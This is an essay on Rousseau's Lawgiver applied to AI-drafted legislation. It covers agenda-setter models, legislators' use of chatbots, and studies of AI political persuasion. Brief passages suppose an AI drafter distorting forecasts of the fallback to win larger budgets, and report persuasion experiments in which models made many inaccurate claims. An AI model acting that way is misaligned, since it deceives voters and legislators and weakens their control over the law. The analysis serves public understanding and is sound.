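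Suppose a city is voting on its annual budget for flood defences. The current level is q, and the median voter's ideal level is m, so half of the other voters want more than m and half want less. Each voter prefers the option closer to their own ideal. A proposal x above q therefore wins the votes of everyone whose ideal is above the midpoint between q and x. It passes if m is at or above that midpoint, so any proposal between q and 2m − q will pass.

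Suppose that the city spends 10 million, the median voter wants 20 million and the drafter wants 45 million. The highest budget that can pass is 2 × 20 − 10, or 30 million, so the drafter proposes 30 million. This moves the budget from 10 million below the median voter's ideal to 10 million above it, which leaves that voter indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. A majority freely approved the budget, but all the benefit went to the drafter and to citizens who already wanted a large budget.

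A worse fallback gives the drafter more power. If a court strikes down the old flood levy, so that a "no" vote would leave the city with no defences, q falls to 0 and a budget of 40 million passes. That budget is twice as far from the median voter's preference as the one that passed before, though the preference has not changed.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for its replacement, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a project so expensive that every voter would rather spend less. Romer and Rosenthal also show that most voters can be better off when the agency may levy some tax without asking them, because if every tax needs approval, the tax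 is zero whenever voters reject a proposal.

The drafter's power over the result is awkward for Rousseau, who wants the people to ratify every law. That power would be greatest at a founding, the occasion for which Rousseau invented the Lawgiver, because a people without laws has none to keep if it rejects the draft.

Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 article presents a theory and proposes a test of it, which they had not finished when they published. The test used school districts in Oregon, where the fallback budget depended on what each district had spent in 1916. The theory predicted that districts with a small 1916 base would now spend more, other things being equal. Their *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) extended the theory to uncertain turnout and to setters who can hold a series of elections.

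The model assumes that the drafter knows what voters want, which was a simplification for a school board but might be nearly true for a superhuman AI. In the model, the drafter's power does no harm when its aims match the median voter's. If both want 20 million, the drafter will propose 20 million, so the danger depends on how far the drafter's aims are from the public's.

### Several votes instead of one

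Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, found that thinking ahead and voting several times may not help voters. In their model, the setter makes a series of proposals, and voters choose between each one and the current default. The winner becomes the new default, and the winner of the last vote becomes law. The setter can adapt each proposal to the previous result, and the voters foresee all of it.

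Their example has four policies. The setter likes W best, then X, then Y, and likes the current policy, Z, least. Three voters rank them as follows:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| A | Z, W, X, Y |
| B | X, Y, Z, W |
| C | Y, Z, W, X |

In a single vote between two policies, Y beats Z, X beats Y, and W beats X. With three rounds to go, the setter proposes Y. The voters know that if they accept it, she will propose X and then W, and W will be the final result. They also know that if they refuse, she can still get from Z to X in the two remaining rounds. A and C prefer W to X, so they accept Y. The setter ends up with her favourite policy, W, even though all three voters prefer Z, the policy they started with.

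Ali and colleagues prove that a setter with enough rounds always gets her favourite outcome if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds once a decision has three or more independent dimensions, as any constitution does. A setter who faces a simpler question can create the condition by bundling that question with other issues. Real voters are less rational than the ones in the model, but short-sighted voters would accept the same sequence of proposals.

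### The moment the drafter chooses

Rousseau did not have this mathematics, but he knew about the effect of a bad fallback. In Book II, chapter 10, he warns that usurpers "always bring about or select troublous times" so that they can pass, under cover of public terror, laws that a people would never accept in cold blood. The moment a lawmaker chooses is therefore one of the surest ways to tell the Lawgiver from the tyrant. He also makes peace and plenty a condition of good lawmaking. In the flood example, waiting for calm keeps q at 10 instead of 0 and takes 10 million off what the drafter can get. (A crisis often changes what people want as well, and the model leaves that out.)

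Ali and colleagues point out that the agenda setter in their model needs a deadline, since earlier work showed that her power shrinks a great deal when negotiations can go on forever. She therefore gains by "inventing excuses" to impose one. A drafter who insists that the people decide by a deadline deserves some of the suspicion that Rousseau directs at usurpers.

The test is imperfect. Two chapters earlier, Rousseau observes that some states are reborn out of civil war, and gives Sparta in the time of Lycurgus as one example. He presumably means that lawmaking should wait until the worst is over, but people living through a crisis may find it hard to tell when that is.

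An AI drafter could also make the fallback look worse than it is, without causing any crisis. Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know what will happen if they refuse a draft. In practice, voters would compare the draft with a forecast, which might come from the same system that wrote the draft. A state can guard against this by getting its forecasts from somewhere else.

### Amendments, rivals and the right to propose

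The simplest answer to the agenda problem is to let people amend the draft. In the flood example, once the drafter has proposed 30 million, one citizen can propose 25 million and another 20 million, which no other amount beats. The decemvirs did something like this in their first year, when they revised their text after public comment. Amendment works less well when a law has many parts. The three voters above would replace Z with Y, Y with X and X with W, and would then all vote to go back to Z. Romer and Rosenthal grant that a controlled agenda at least always produces a decision.

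Rival drafts also help, because a proposal of 30 loses to any rival closer to 20. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition would remove all the setter's power, and they expected opposition to be hard to organise. AI should make a second draft much easier to write, but that draft is less useful if it comes from a copy of the same system, which will have the same leanings.

A safe fallback may be the most reliable protection, since it works even if nobody can write an alternative. If the law keeps last year's flood budget in force after a "no" vote, and that budget is 18 million, the drafter can get no more than 22 million. Rousseau gives established states a similar fallback, because he holds that old laws stay in force until the people revoke them. He also insists that the people can revoke any law, even a fundamental one, so no vote is the last, and the drafter loses the final deadline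 on which its power depends.

Rousseau is less clear about who may propose laws. In Book IV he mentions the right to make and discuss proposals, which the government is "always most careful to leave solely to its members", and then says that the subject would need a treatise of its own. The remark sounds like a complaint. But in the dedication of his *Discourse on Inequality* (1754), he wishes for a state in which only the magistrates may propose new laws and the citizens are content to approve them. He argues that letting anybody propose laws at pleasure would lead to self-interested and ill-conceived schemes, as it did in Athens. He was addressing the rulers of Geneva and flattering them at length, so the passage may overstate what he believed. It also gives the power to propose laws to the people who command men, which is hard to reconcile with his later warning about the Lawgiver.

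Putterman (2005), in *Rousseau on the People as Legislative Gatekeepers, Not Framers*, thinks that the magistrates' role is close to Rousseau's real view. Putterman argues that Rousseau gives the people only a right to take part in an agenda that others set, whereas the scholar John T. Scott holds that the people alone drafts the laws. If Putterman is right, an AI drafter fits Rousseau's republic more easily than one might expect. But if taking part means only voting yes or no, the flood example shows that voters can reject anything worse than what they have but can't get the 20 million that the median voter wants unless someone proposes it.

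Rousseau does take two questions out of everyone's control. Every regular assembly, held on a date fixed by law, must vote on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave its current officials in charge. Neither question concerns the Lawgiver, because Rousseau assumes his work will be finished by then. A state that kept an AI drafter permanently would need to add a third question, whether to keep the drafter, and someone other than the AI would have to write it.

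## How legislatures use AI to draft, and who decides

AI has mostly entered lawmaking without anyone appointing it as a drafter. Legislators and their aides began using chatbots on their own, often with no rule requiring them to disclose it. How close the AI comes to the Lawgiver's position depends on who chose the law's aim, who wrote the text, who could change it and who voted.

Surveys are not much help with these questions. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary 2026 data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the international organisation of national parliaments, in which 88 per cent of parliaments report using AI. That covers any use, so a parliament that only summarises its debates with AI would presumably count as much as one that drafts bills with it. The figure may also miss some use, because parliaments can't report use they don't know about. Officials from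 23 parliaments who met in Rome discussed "shadow AI", meaning tools that members and staff use without their parliament's approval.

### The House of Representatives

In the US House of Representatives, nonpartisan lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into bills. The office's head, Warren Burke, told a House subcommittee that it prepared 21,484 amendments and 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), almost three times as many bills as members introduced (*Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, 2025).

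In August 2026 the news site Politico reported that aides and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills. Politico spoke to eight current and former officials, according to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). A person who has advised the office on the technology said its lawyers now spend longer fixing an AI draft than they would writing the bill themselves. Other outlets repeated the claim, but it is an anonymous estimate, and nobody seems to have timed the work.

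Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* describes bills that cite earlier statutes incorrectly and define "state" in ways that leave out Washington DC and tribal nations. Wade Ballou, who ran the House Office of the Legislative Counsel until 2024, said that AI can't tell whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. The choice matters because a deduction is usually worth more to people in higher tax brackets, while a grant can reach people who owe no tax. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but someone will still have to decide who should get the money.

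The office also has a Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a proposal would change existing law and returns an error if it can't determine where a change belongs. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly helps people write bills, the suite helps people read them.

Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’: AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* reports the story alongside a 72 per cent rise in requests to the office. That figure is weak evidence about AI because it compares only the first 60 days of two Congresses, and Burke did not attribute the rise to AI. Stan reports from Burke's later testimony that requests rose 5.7 per cent over thirteen months. The number of bills was also growing before chatbots existed, from 6,536 in 2015 and 2016 to 9,709 in 2021 and 2022. The office was already overloaded when AI arrived, and its lawyers have less experience than they used to. In 2025, 58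 per cent of its 78 attorneys had served for less than ten years.

To save time, the office now lets clients who already have a text ask for formatting only, with no legal review. Burke presented this as a sensible way to sort requests, and it may well be, but it also means a bill written by a chatbot could reach the House in proper form before any lawyer has read it.

Members can still change a bill after that. The defence bill for 2025 was 1,008 pages long when it left its committee. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338, and the bill grew to 1,484 pages. This process is far from the agenda-setter model, in which members can only accept or reject a single proposal. But the right to amend is most useful to members who know what the text contains, and few members can have read all 1,484 pages.

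Congress has no general rule about drafting with AI, so aides make their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one aide who won't use AI to produce anything in her boss's name, and a Republican aide who writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot. His subcommittee has also used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. Using AI to prepare hearings leaves no trace in a statute, but it affects what members hear before they vote.

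It can be hard to tell afterwards what the AI did. In June 2026 a post by Representative Anna Paulina Luna suggested that her staff had used Claude on a bill. In a later post she seemed to confirm that it had edited the text, but she deleted that post and wrote that it had only produced a summary.

### Legislators who say they use it

Some lawmakers have said publicly that they used AI to draft legislation. In 2023 the California congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written and called it the first piece of federal legislation by AI, as McQue recounts in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* The resolution only expressed support for Congress focusing on AI. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) gives more substantial examples. Clyde Vanel, a New York assembly member, used AI in 2023 to research and draft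 a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona state representative, used ChatGPT in 2024 to write part of a bill on political deepfakes. In each case the legislator chose the subject and colleagues could amend the text.

The Porto Alegre ordinance of 2023 is an early and unusually complete example of AI drafting. A councillor had asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, lists the ordinance and the Arizona bill as laws with clauses written by ChatGPT. The council could have amended or rejected the ordinance, but it did not know that AI had written it, so the councillors could not consider whether that was a reason to read it more carefully.

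Several South Dakota legislators talked openly about AI after their 2026 session. One of them, Kent Roe, uses Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to improve his bills but not to write them from scratch. According to News From The States, he checks whether it is working by asking ten times and seeing whether nine of the answers are similar. That would catch random errors but not a consistent mistake or leaning, because all ten answers come from the same model.

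Scott Odenbach, another South Dakota legislator, has asked Grok for first drafts of bills, but Brookings Register's *South Dakota lawmakers’ use of AI brings excitement, worries* reports that he couldn't recall which ones. He wants a human to stay involved. Al Novstrup, a senator who gets arguments for and against bills from AI, compares it to using a library or an internet search. Dakota Free Press' *Numerous legislators surrendering duty to artificial intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, calls this lazy. The library comparison is fair for finding facts, but AI can also write a legislator's speech, which a library can't do.

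Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, gives the most detailed account of a careful process. She asked AI tools how other states protect the data they hold, and found a State Information Practices Act through the results. She contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and then introduced a bill based on California's law. She says she always has another person review the result. Priestley chose the aim, but the search influenced which law she used as a model, which is quite a large part of writing a bill.

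### Legislators who don't say so

People who volunteer that they use AI are unlikely to be typical. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for undisclosed use in written statements to the UK Parliament and in motions, which are proposals by members of the Swedish parliament. To train a program to tell human from AI prose, they had a model summarise 1,400 older texts from each country and then had AI write new texts from the summaries. The program gives each word and pair of words a weight, and labels a passage as AI-written if the weights add up to zero or more.

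They then ran it on texts from 2021 onwards.

| Texts | Period | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK written statements | 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK written statements | 2026, to late April | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish motions | 2025–26, to mid-April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The early rows check for false alarms, since modern chatbots were not yet publicly available. For paragraphs in UK statements, the false alarm rate was 3.5 per cent in 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT came out, so the true figure for 2026 is probably a few points below 15.5 per cent. The whole-text results are more reliable, with one false alarm in each country in the first period. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for chatbot names and related words, and found no text that disclosed using AI. They found no significant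 difference between parties, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*.

The headline of Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (September 2026) overstates the research. The researchers deliberately left out transcribed speeches and examined no bills. The Swedish motions come closest to lawmaking, because members use them to put proposals to parliament.

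The method also can't show who made the decisions. The AI texts in the training set came from summaries of what a politician had wanted to say. A member who works in the same way, listing the points and leaving the prose to a chatbot, has decided nearly everything that matters, but the program would flag the motion just as it would flag one from a member who asked for a motion and signed whatever came back.

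### Rules without a vote

Agencies write many of the rules that people live under, and no legislature votes on most of these. McQue describes a reported plan by the Trump administration to draft federal transportation regulations with Google's Gemini. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered every state agency to use a tool from the company Vulcan Technologies as part of an effort to cut regulation by a third. (McQue also names the federal Department of Education as a user of Vulcan's tool, which the company's chief executive denied in a comment under the article.)

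Virginia's governor set the goal, but only as a number. An AI tool scans the state's rules and identifies what agencies could streamline, so it has some influence over which protections are removed. Officials can overrule the tool, and its power will depend on how often they do.

In the United States, federal agencies must consider comments from the public before they adopt most rules. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, fears that AI will flood this process with comments, and that agencies will start to ignore them because they can't tell which are real. AI would then be writing the rules and also keeping agencies from considering objections to them. Even without AI, Rousseau would not call an agency rule a law, because the government makes it without the people.

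The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) describes a system that would suggest and draft laws and track their effects through court judgments and public services. The government said the system could speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. The government's white paper is more cautious. It puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law" and provides for human oversight, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports.

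Progress appears to be slower than the announcement suggested. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the government launched an AI adviser for the cabinet in September 2026. But in November the cabinet's secretary general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that the government was developing its legislative intelligence system, according to *مريم الحمادي* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. If the system works as planned, it will choose many of the problems and propose solutions. Ministers and rulers will decide what to do with its proposals, because the country has no elected parliament that can refuse a federal law.

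### Drawing a line by function

Mauro Zamboni, a law professor at Stockholm University, divides the work of legislatures into epistemic functions and legislative judgment, according to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). The epistemic functions are gathering, organising, comparing and communicating knowledge. Legislative judgment means choosing the future direction of the law, balancing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. Zamboni argues that AI can greatly strengthen the epistemic functions, but that judgment should stay with institutions that have democratic authority.

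This is close to Rousseau's distinction between seeing the good and willing it, and it works well for easy cases. Priestley's survey of other states' laws is epistemic, and voting is a matter of judgment. Drafting is harder to classify. Putting a policy into words looks like communication, but it can involve a choice between a deduction and a grant, which the chatbot makes if the aide who asked for the bill never thought about it.

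Zamboni supports the division by contrasting legislation, which creates a future, with AI, whose knowledge depends on the past. Calo similarly says that language models learn from existing laws and may keep lawmakers conforming to them. Ricaud and Galushko's simulated constitutions fit this pattern, since they mostly recombined familiar ideas. But human legislators also have only the past to learn from, and the system that Koster and colleagues trained on records of old games produced a rule that beat the standard ones. Zamboni's appeal to responsibility seems stronger, since it would still apply to an AI that could foresee the effects of a law better than anyone.

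### Krell's amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, wants to put a similar limit into the state constitution. She planned to introduce an amendment on 7 December 2026 that would forbid AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Lawmakers could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and the amendment would not ban AI drafting outright. A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgment in creating it.

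The amendment would need approval from two-thirds of each house and then from the voters. Krell chose this route over an ordinary bill because it ends with a public vote. The proposal to protect human lawmaking would therefore go through something much like ratification in Rousseau's sense. Very few of the laws it protects do.

Krell did not explain how anyone would determine whether AI had replaced human judgment. Calo objects that such a rule needs to be precise about what is banned and for whom. The penalty makes this objection more serious, because anyone who disliked a law could try to overturn it by arguing that legislators hadn't really thought about it, and a court would have to reconstruct what went on in their offices. A program like the one Suvanto and colleagues built would not help much, since it detects AI's wording and the amendment is about decisions.

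A rule about procedure would be easier to enforce. Rey reports that Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires each institutional document to carry a colour-coded declaration of how much AI was involved, and that a fully automated document can't serve as an official source, however good it is. The POPVOX Foundation, a US group that works on modernising legislatures, proposes that humans should always vote, sign and authenticate the record, while drafting may become more automated. Such rules are clear, but a legislator can follow them all and still sign a text without reading it.

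### Staff and lobbyists already write the bills

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that legislators seldom write their own bills. Staff members write many of them, and interest groups and lobbyists write others, which lawmakers sometimes adopt almost unchanged. If a lobbyist's bill is valid law once the legislature passes it, it is not obvious why the same bill from a chatbot should be void. Calo says that interns about twenty years old write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them, though he notes that senior staff check the interns' drafts.

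TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes an earlier way of working under Ward Hussey, the main drafter of US tax law for much of the period after the Second World War. Committee members first settled the concepts. Hussey then questioned the staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the text. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require a text before it debated a bill, and more proposals came from outside groups. On this account, chatbots have sped up an existing shift toward writing the text before, or without, working out the policy.

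Coglianese's comparison shows that a human author doesn't guarantee that the people who vote on a bill use their own judgment, but chatbots still differ from lobbyists. Legislators usually know whom a lobbyist works for and can ask him why a clause is there. A chatbot will also answer, but Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer whom McQue interviewed, argues that nobody can hold it accountable for its choice of words. Lobbyists also compete with each other, while a few AI systems may be drafting for hundreds of offices at once. When the bill is about AI, the system's maker is itself an interest group. Priestley wonders whether an AI will be open about its own risks, although one surprised her by giving data on them when she asked.

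According to TaxProf Blog, a better use for AI is to have staff go back and forth with it before settling on a text. A system that asked the questions Hussey used to ask might be more useful to a legislature than one that produces a finished bill.

### Less than a Lawgiver, or more

| Case | Who chose the aim | Who wrote the text | Who could change it | Who voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills from chatbots in the US House | A member or an outside group | The chatbot, often with House lawyers | Lawyers, committees and members | Congress, if the bill gets that far |
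| Priestley's bill in Vermont | Priestley | Priestley, with help from AI and a California model | Colleagues | The state legislature, if the bill gets that far |
| Porto Alegre, 2023 | A councillor | ChatGPT | The council | The council, unaware of the author |
| AI-assisted agency rules in the US | Elected and appointed officials | Officials and AI | Officials, often after public comment | Nobody |
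| The UAE's plan | Ministers, prompted by AI | AI and officials | Ministers and rulers | No elected body with a veto |

In most present cases, AI does less than Rousseau's Lawgiver. Someone else picks the subject, the AI supplies part of the wording, and the result is an ordinary statute under an existing constitution. A clerk in Rousseau's time might have done the same work. This is true however many such bills there are, although many small choices of wording that all lean the same way could add up to a change that nobody voted for.

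The Porto Alegre case matches the form of the Lawgiver's office almost exactly. The AI wrote the text, had no power to enact it and had no further role once the council voted. But the ordinance was about water meters, and a councillor had already decided what it should do. The UAE's plan is closer in scale, because the system would review the whole body of law and recommend changes. But the plan lacks the free vote of the people, and the system's work would never be finished.

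AI would exceed the Lawgiver's office, even without formal power, if its words became binding and nobody had examined them. Priestley reports a worry among policy staff that a lobbyist could give a committee chair an amendment from a chatbot, the committee could adopt it without sending it to the legislature's lawyers, and it could pass without legal review. She knows of no example, and Stan's account of Congress identifies no bill written entirely by AI that reached a vote. The House's formatting track removes one of the readers who might have stopped such a text, and others may be too overworked to catch it.

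Mark Egge argued at a meeting of US state legislatures in July 2026 that the amount of review should depend on the stakes and that blanket requirements for a human check are becoming outdated. Rey takes this to mean that fewer decisions would need a human check each year as AI systems build up a good record. That is reasonable for spelling and cross-references, but for the content of laws it comes close to the promise of obedience that Rousseau thought no people could make. The legislature would never formally make that promise, and members would still vote on every bill, but they would know less and less about what they were voting for.

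## Persuading without convincing

A vote means little if the voters don't understand what they are voting on, and Rousseau expects a new people to understand very little of its Lawgiver's draft. Since the Lawgiver can use neither force nor reasoning, he must rely on "an authority of a different order", which carries people along without violence and persuades them without convincing.

### Why reasoning fails

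One obstacle is language. Wise men who speak to the people in the language of the wise can't make themselves understood, and Rousseau thinks many ideas can't be translated into popular language. He singles out ideas that are too general and objects that are too far away. A state pension involves both. People don't see the ratio of workers to pensioners in their daily lives, and a worker of thirty pays contributions out of this month's wages for a benefit that is decades away.

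The other obstacle is private interest. Rousseau says that each person likes only the plan of government that suits him, so he finds it hard to see what he would gain from the sacrifices that good laws demand. A clearer explanation doesn't remove this obstacle. In the Geneva Manuscript, Rousseau imagines a man who knows perfectly well what justice is but asks what interest he has in being just. The man also complains that he has no assurance that others would keep the rules towards him if he kept them. In *Creating Citizens*, Dahlsten calls this man the independent reasoner. Rousseau's answer is to enlighten the man's reason and "warm his heart with new feelings", which Dahlsten argues reasoning alone can't supply. Rousseau left this chapter out of the published *Social Contract*, but Dahlsten finds the same character in Book I, in the man who thinks that paying his share hurts him more than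 withholding it would hurt anyone else.

Rousseau overstates the case against reasoning with citizens. Even a selfish man may have good reason to vote for a law that binds everyone, because it also restrains other people. A fisherman who would never limit his own catch alone may vote for a limit that also binds his rivals. But self-interest gives him no reason to vote for a law that burdens him for somebody else's benefit. For laws like that, Rousseau needs citizens who already care about the community, and a founder doesn't have them yet, because good laws are supposed to produce them.

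### Force, proof, persuasion and manipulation

Force changes what people do by compelling or threatening them, whatever they believe. Proof gives them reasons that show a claim is true, in steps they can check for themselves. Persuasion includes any speech that brings people to accept something, with or without proof. Manipulation bypasses people's judgement, for instance by hiding a relevant fact, playing on a fear or concealing who is speaking. One rough test for manipulation is whether the method would still work if people knew about it. A stirring speech can still move listeners who know that the speaker means to move them, but a forged letter stops working once they know it is forged.

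In Rousseau's French, to convince (*convaincre*) is to win over the mind with arguments, and to persuade (*persuader*) is to win over the heart or will. The Lawgiver therefore persuades without proof. The phrase "persuading without convincing" doesn't by itself show whether he also manipulates. Cole's translation makes the passage sound worse than it is by describing the authority as "constraining without violence". The French verb is *entraîner*, to carry along, for which John Scott's more recent translation has "motivate".

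Rousseau used almost the same words in his posthumous *Essai sur l'origine des langues* (Essay on the Origin of Languages). He argues that passions, not needs, made people speak, so they spoke in figures of speech and poetry long before they reasoned. In his example, a frightened savage sees strangers as bigger and stronger than himself and calls them giants. He notices only after much experience that they are his own size, and then invents the word "man". The first language would have had maxims instead of arguments, and it "would persuade without convincing". In his account, languages became more exact and colder as knowledge spread, and the Greeks lost the art of moving people while they cultivated the art of convincing them.

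The essay's last chapter gives this a political meaning. Rousseau says that in ancient times persuasion took the place of public force, so rulers needed eloquence. Modern rulers, he says, have soldiers and put up notices on street corners, and they have nothing to say to the people except "give money". He calls a language servile if an assembled people can't hear and follow it. In this chapter, free peoples use persuasion instead of force. The story of the giants is less reassuring, because the man who speaks in figures doesn't know he is doing so and believes something false.

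### What the phrase permits

Critics have long found it odd that a theory of equality and consent should depend on a solitary lawgiver. Kelly (1987), in *To Persuade without Convincing*, argues that the Lawgiver compromises neither principle. On his reading, true citizenship in Rousseau rests on feeling, and neither coercion nor reason can create it. The Lawgiver must therefore appeal to people's feelings to make them citizens, and he isn't withholding an argument that could have worked instead. The last chapter of Rousseau's essay on languages supports this reading, and so does the people's right to vote the draft down. But an unforced vote may still be manipulated, and Kelly concedes that Rousseau may leave too much room for fanaticism.

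Garsten (2009), in *Saving Persuasion*, draws a direct link between the Lawgiver's method and fanaticism. He can't be objecting to rhetoric in general, because the book defends it as a proper part of democratic politics. His complaint is that Rousseau's kind aims to "reconstitute individuals from within", through a musical sort of speech that reaches communal feelings people have before they reason. An ordinary speaker who wants the votes of farmers starts from what farmers already think, and they can judge whether he has understood them. Rousseau's Lawgiver wants to change what they are, which leaves them with less of a settled view to judge him by. This reading rests on the Lawgiver's task of transforming human nature, and it is hard to answer on that ground. (Ezbidi, in an article on Rousseau's doctrine of "soft power", makes the related point that a man without force can still have power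 over what people want.)

Planinc (2022), in *The Figurative Foundations of Rousseau's Politics*, thinks the Lawgiver's language consists of images. She starts from the argument of William Warburton, an English bishop whom Rousseau mentions at the end of his chapter on the Lawgiver, that Egyptian hieroglyphs began as public writing for ordinary people and became secret only later. Rousseau's essay gives a similar example of speaking in objects. When the Persian king Darius invaded Scythia, the Scythian king sent him a frog, a bird, a mouse and five arrows, without a word. The message was that the Persians would die by the arrows unless they could fly, burrow or hide in the water. Rousseau says a threatening letter would only have made Darius laugh.

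Planinc's boldest claim is that Rousseau himself persuaded without convincing. His *Discourse on Inequality* describes a natural man, free and equal to others, in a state that Rousseau admits may never have existed. This image proves nothing, but she thinks it has persuaded much of the modern world that people are free and equal by nature. If she is right, an image can persuade without convincing and still do much good.

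Her evidence that Rousseau had read Warburton is strong. Ancient sources differ on the list of gifts to Darius, and Rousseau's version matches a note that Warburton's French translator added. Her view that images come before music in Rousseau's account of persuasion is less secure. In the essay's first chapter he says that, when it comes to moving the heart, repeated speech affects us more than the sight of an object, and that sounds are what arouse our interest. That supports Kelly and Garsten, who both stress music. The dispute matters less for lawmaking than it seems to, since neither a song nor a picture lets citizens check whether a law is good.

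### Plato's preambles

Plato had already asked how a lawmaker should talk to the people who must obey him. In the *Laws*, an old Athenian designing a colony compares two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves and just gives orders, while the other treats free people, asks about their illness, explains it, and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded them. The Athenian wants laws to work like the second doctor, so he puts a persuasive preamble before the command and the penalty. His sample law requires men to marry between thirty and thirty-five or pay a yearly fine, and he justifies it in the preamble by arguing that people share in immortality by leaving children behind.

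Some of Plato's preambles try to convince, and others only persuade. The one against atheism is a long philosophical argument. The one on temple robbery tells a man who feels the urge to rob that it comes from an ancient curse, and advises him to seek purification and good company, or else to die. Another warns murderers about punishment in the next world. The Athenian also raises the obvious objection when he imagines a rough-and-ready doctor laughing at his colleague for teaching medicine to a patient who only wants to get well.

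Plato's lawmaker has an easier task than Rousseau's. His preamble comes with a penalty, so a citizen it doesn't persuade will still obey or pay the fine. Rousseau's Lawgiver has to win the vote by persuasion alone, and if he fails there is no law. Plato's careful doctor also needs a lot of time, which is why Plato gives him only free patients. Both philosophers assume that no lawmaker could sit down with every citizen.

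### An AI that can talk to everyone

An AI system can talk with each citizen individually. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (2026) describes language models as able to gather public information on request, fit it to the user's level of expertise and converse in dozens of languages. It also lists risks, including confident falsehoods and political bias. If the gap between the language of Rousseau's Lawgiver and that of the people comes from hard words and unfamiliar ideas, an AI could probably close most of it, and the Lawgiver would have less excuse for not giving his reasons.

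Most of the research, however, measures whether AI can change people's minds, not whether it helps them understand. The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The models had instructions to persuade them, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

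A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. The researchers also told the models to use different strategies. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Rousseau would recommend something more like telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values, but the moral approach did worse than the plain instruction. Fitting the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

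Ordinary people responded more to evidence than to rhetoric, which seems to count against Rousseau's premise, but participants could hardly check many factual claims in nine minutes. When told to use facts, the newest version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining every technique that made it more persuasive would move people 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. Participants got what looked like proof without the chance to test it, which is a form of persuading without convincing that Rousseau didn't describe.

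The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest system might therefore persuade about as well as a careless one, if its developers trained it to be accurate as well as persuasive.

A second large study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, appeared in Nature in December 2025. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the American part randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect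 occurred despite that disclosure. They didn't know which of its claims were wrong. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary for Nature, the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful.

### When facts stop helping

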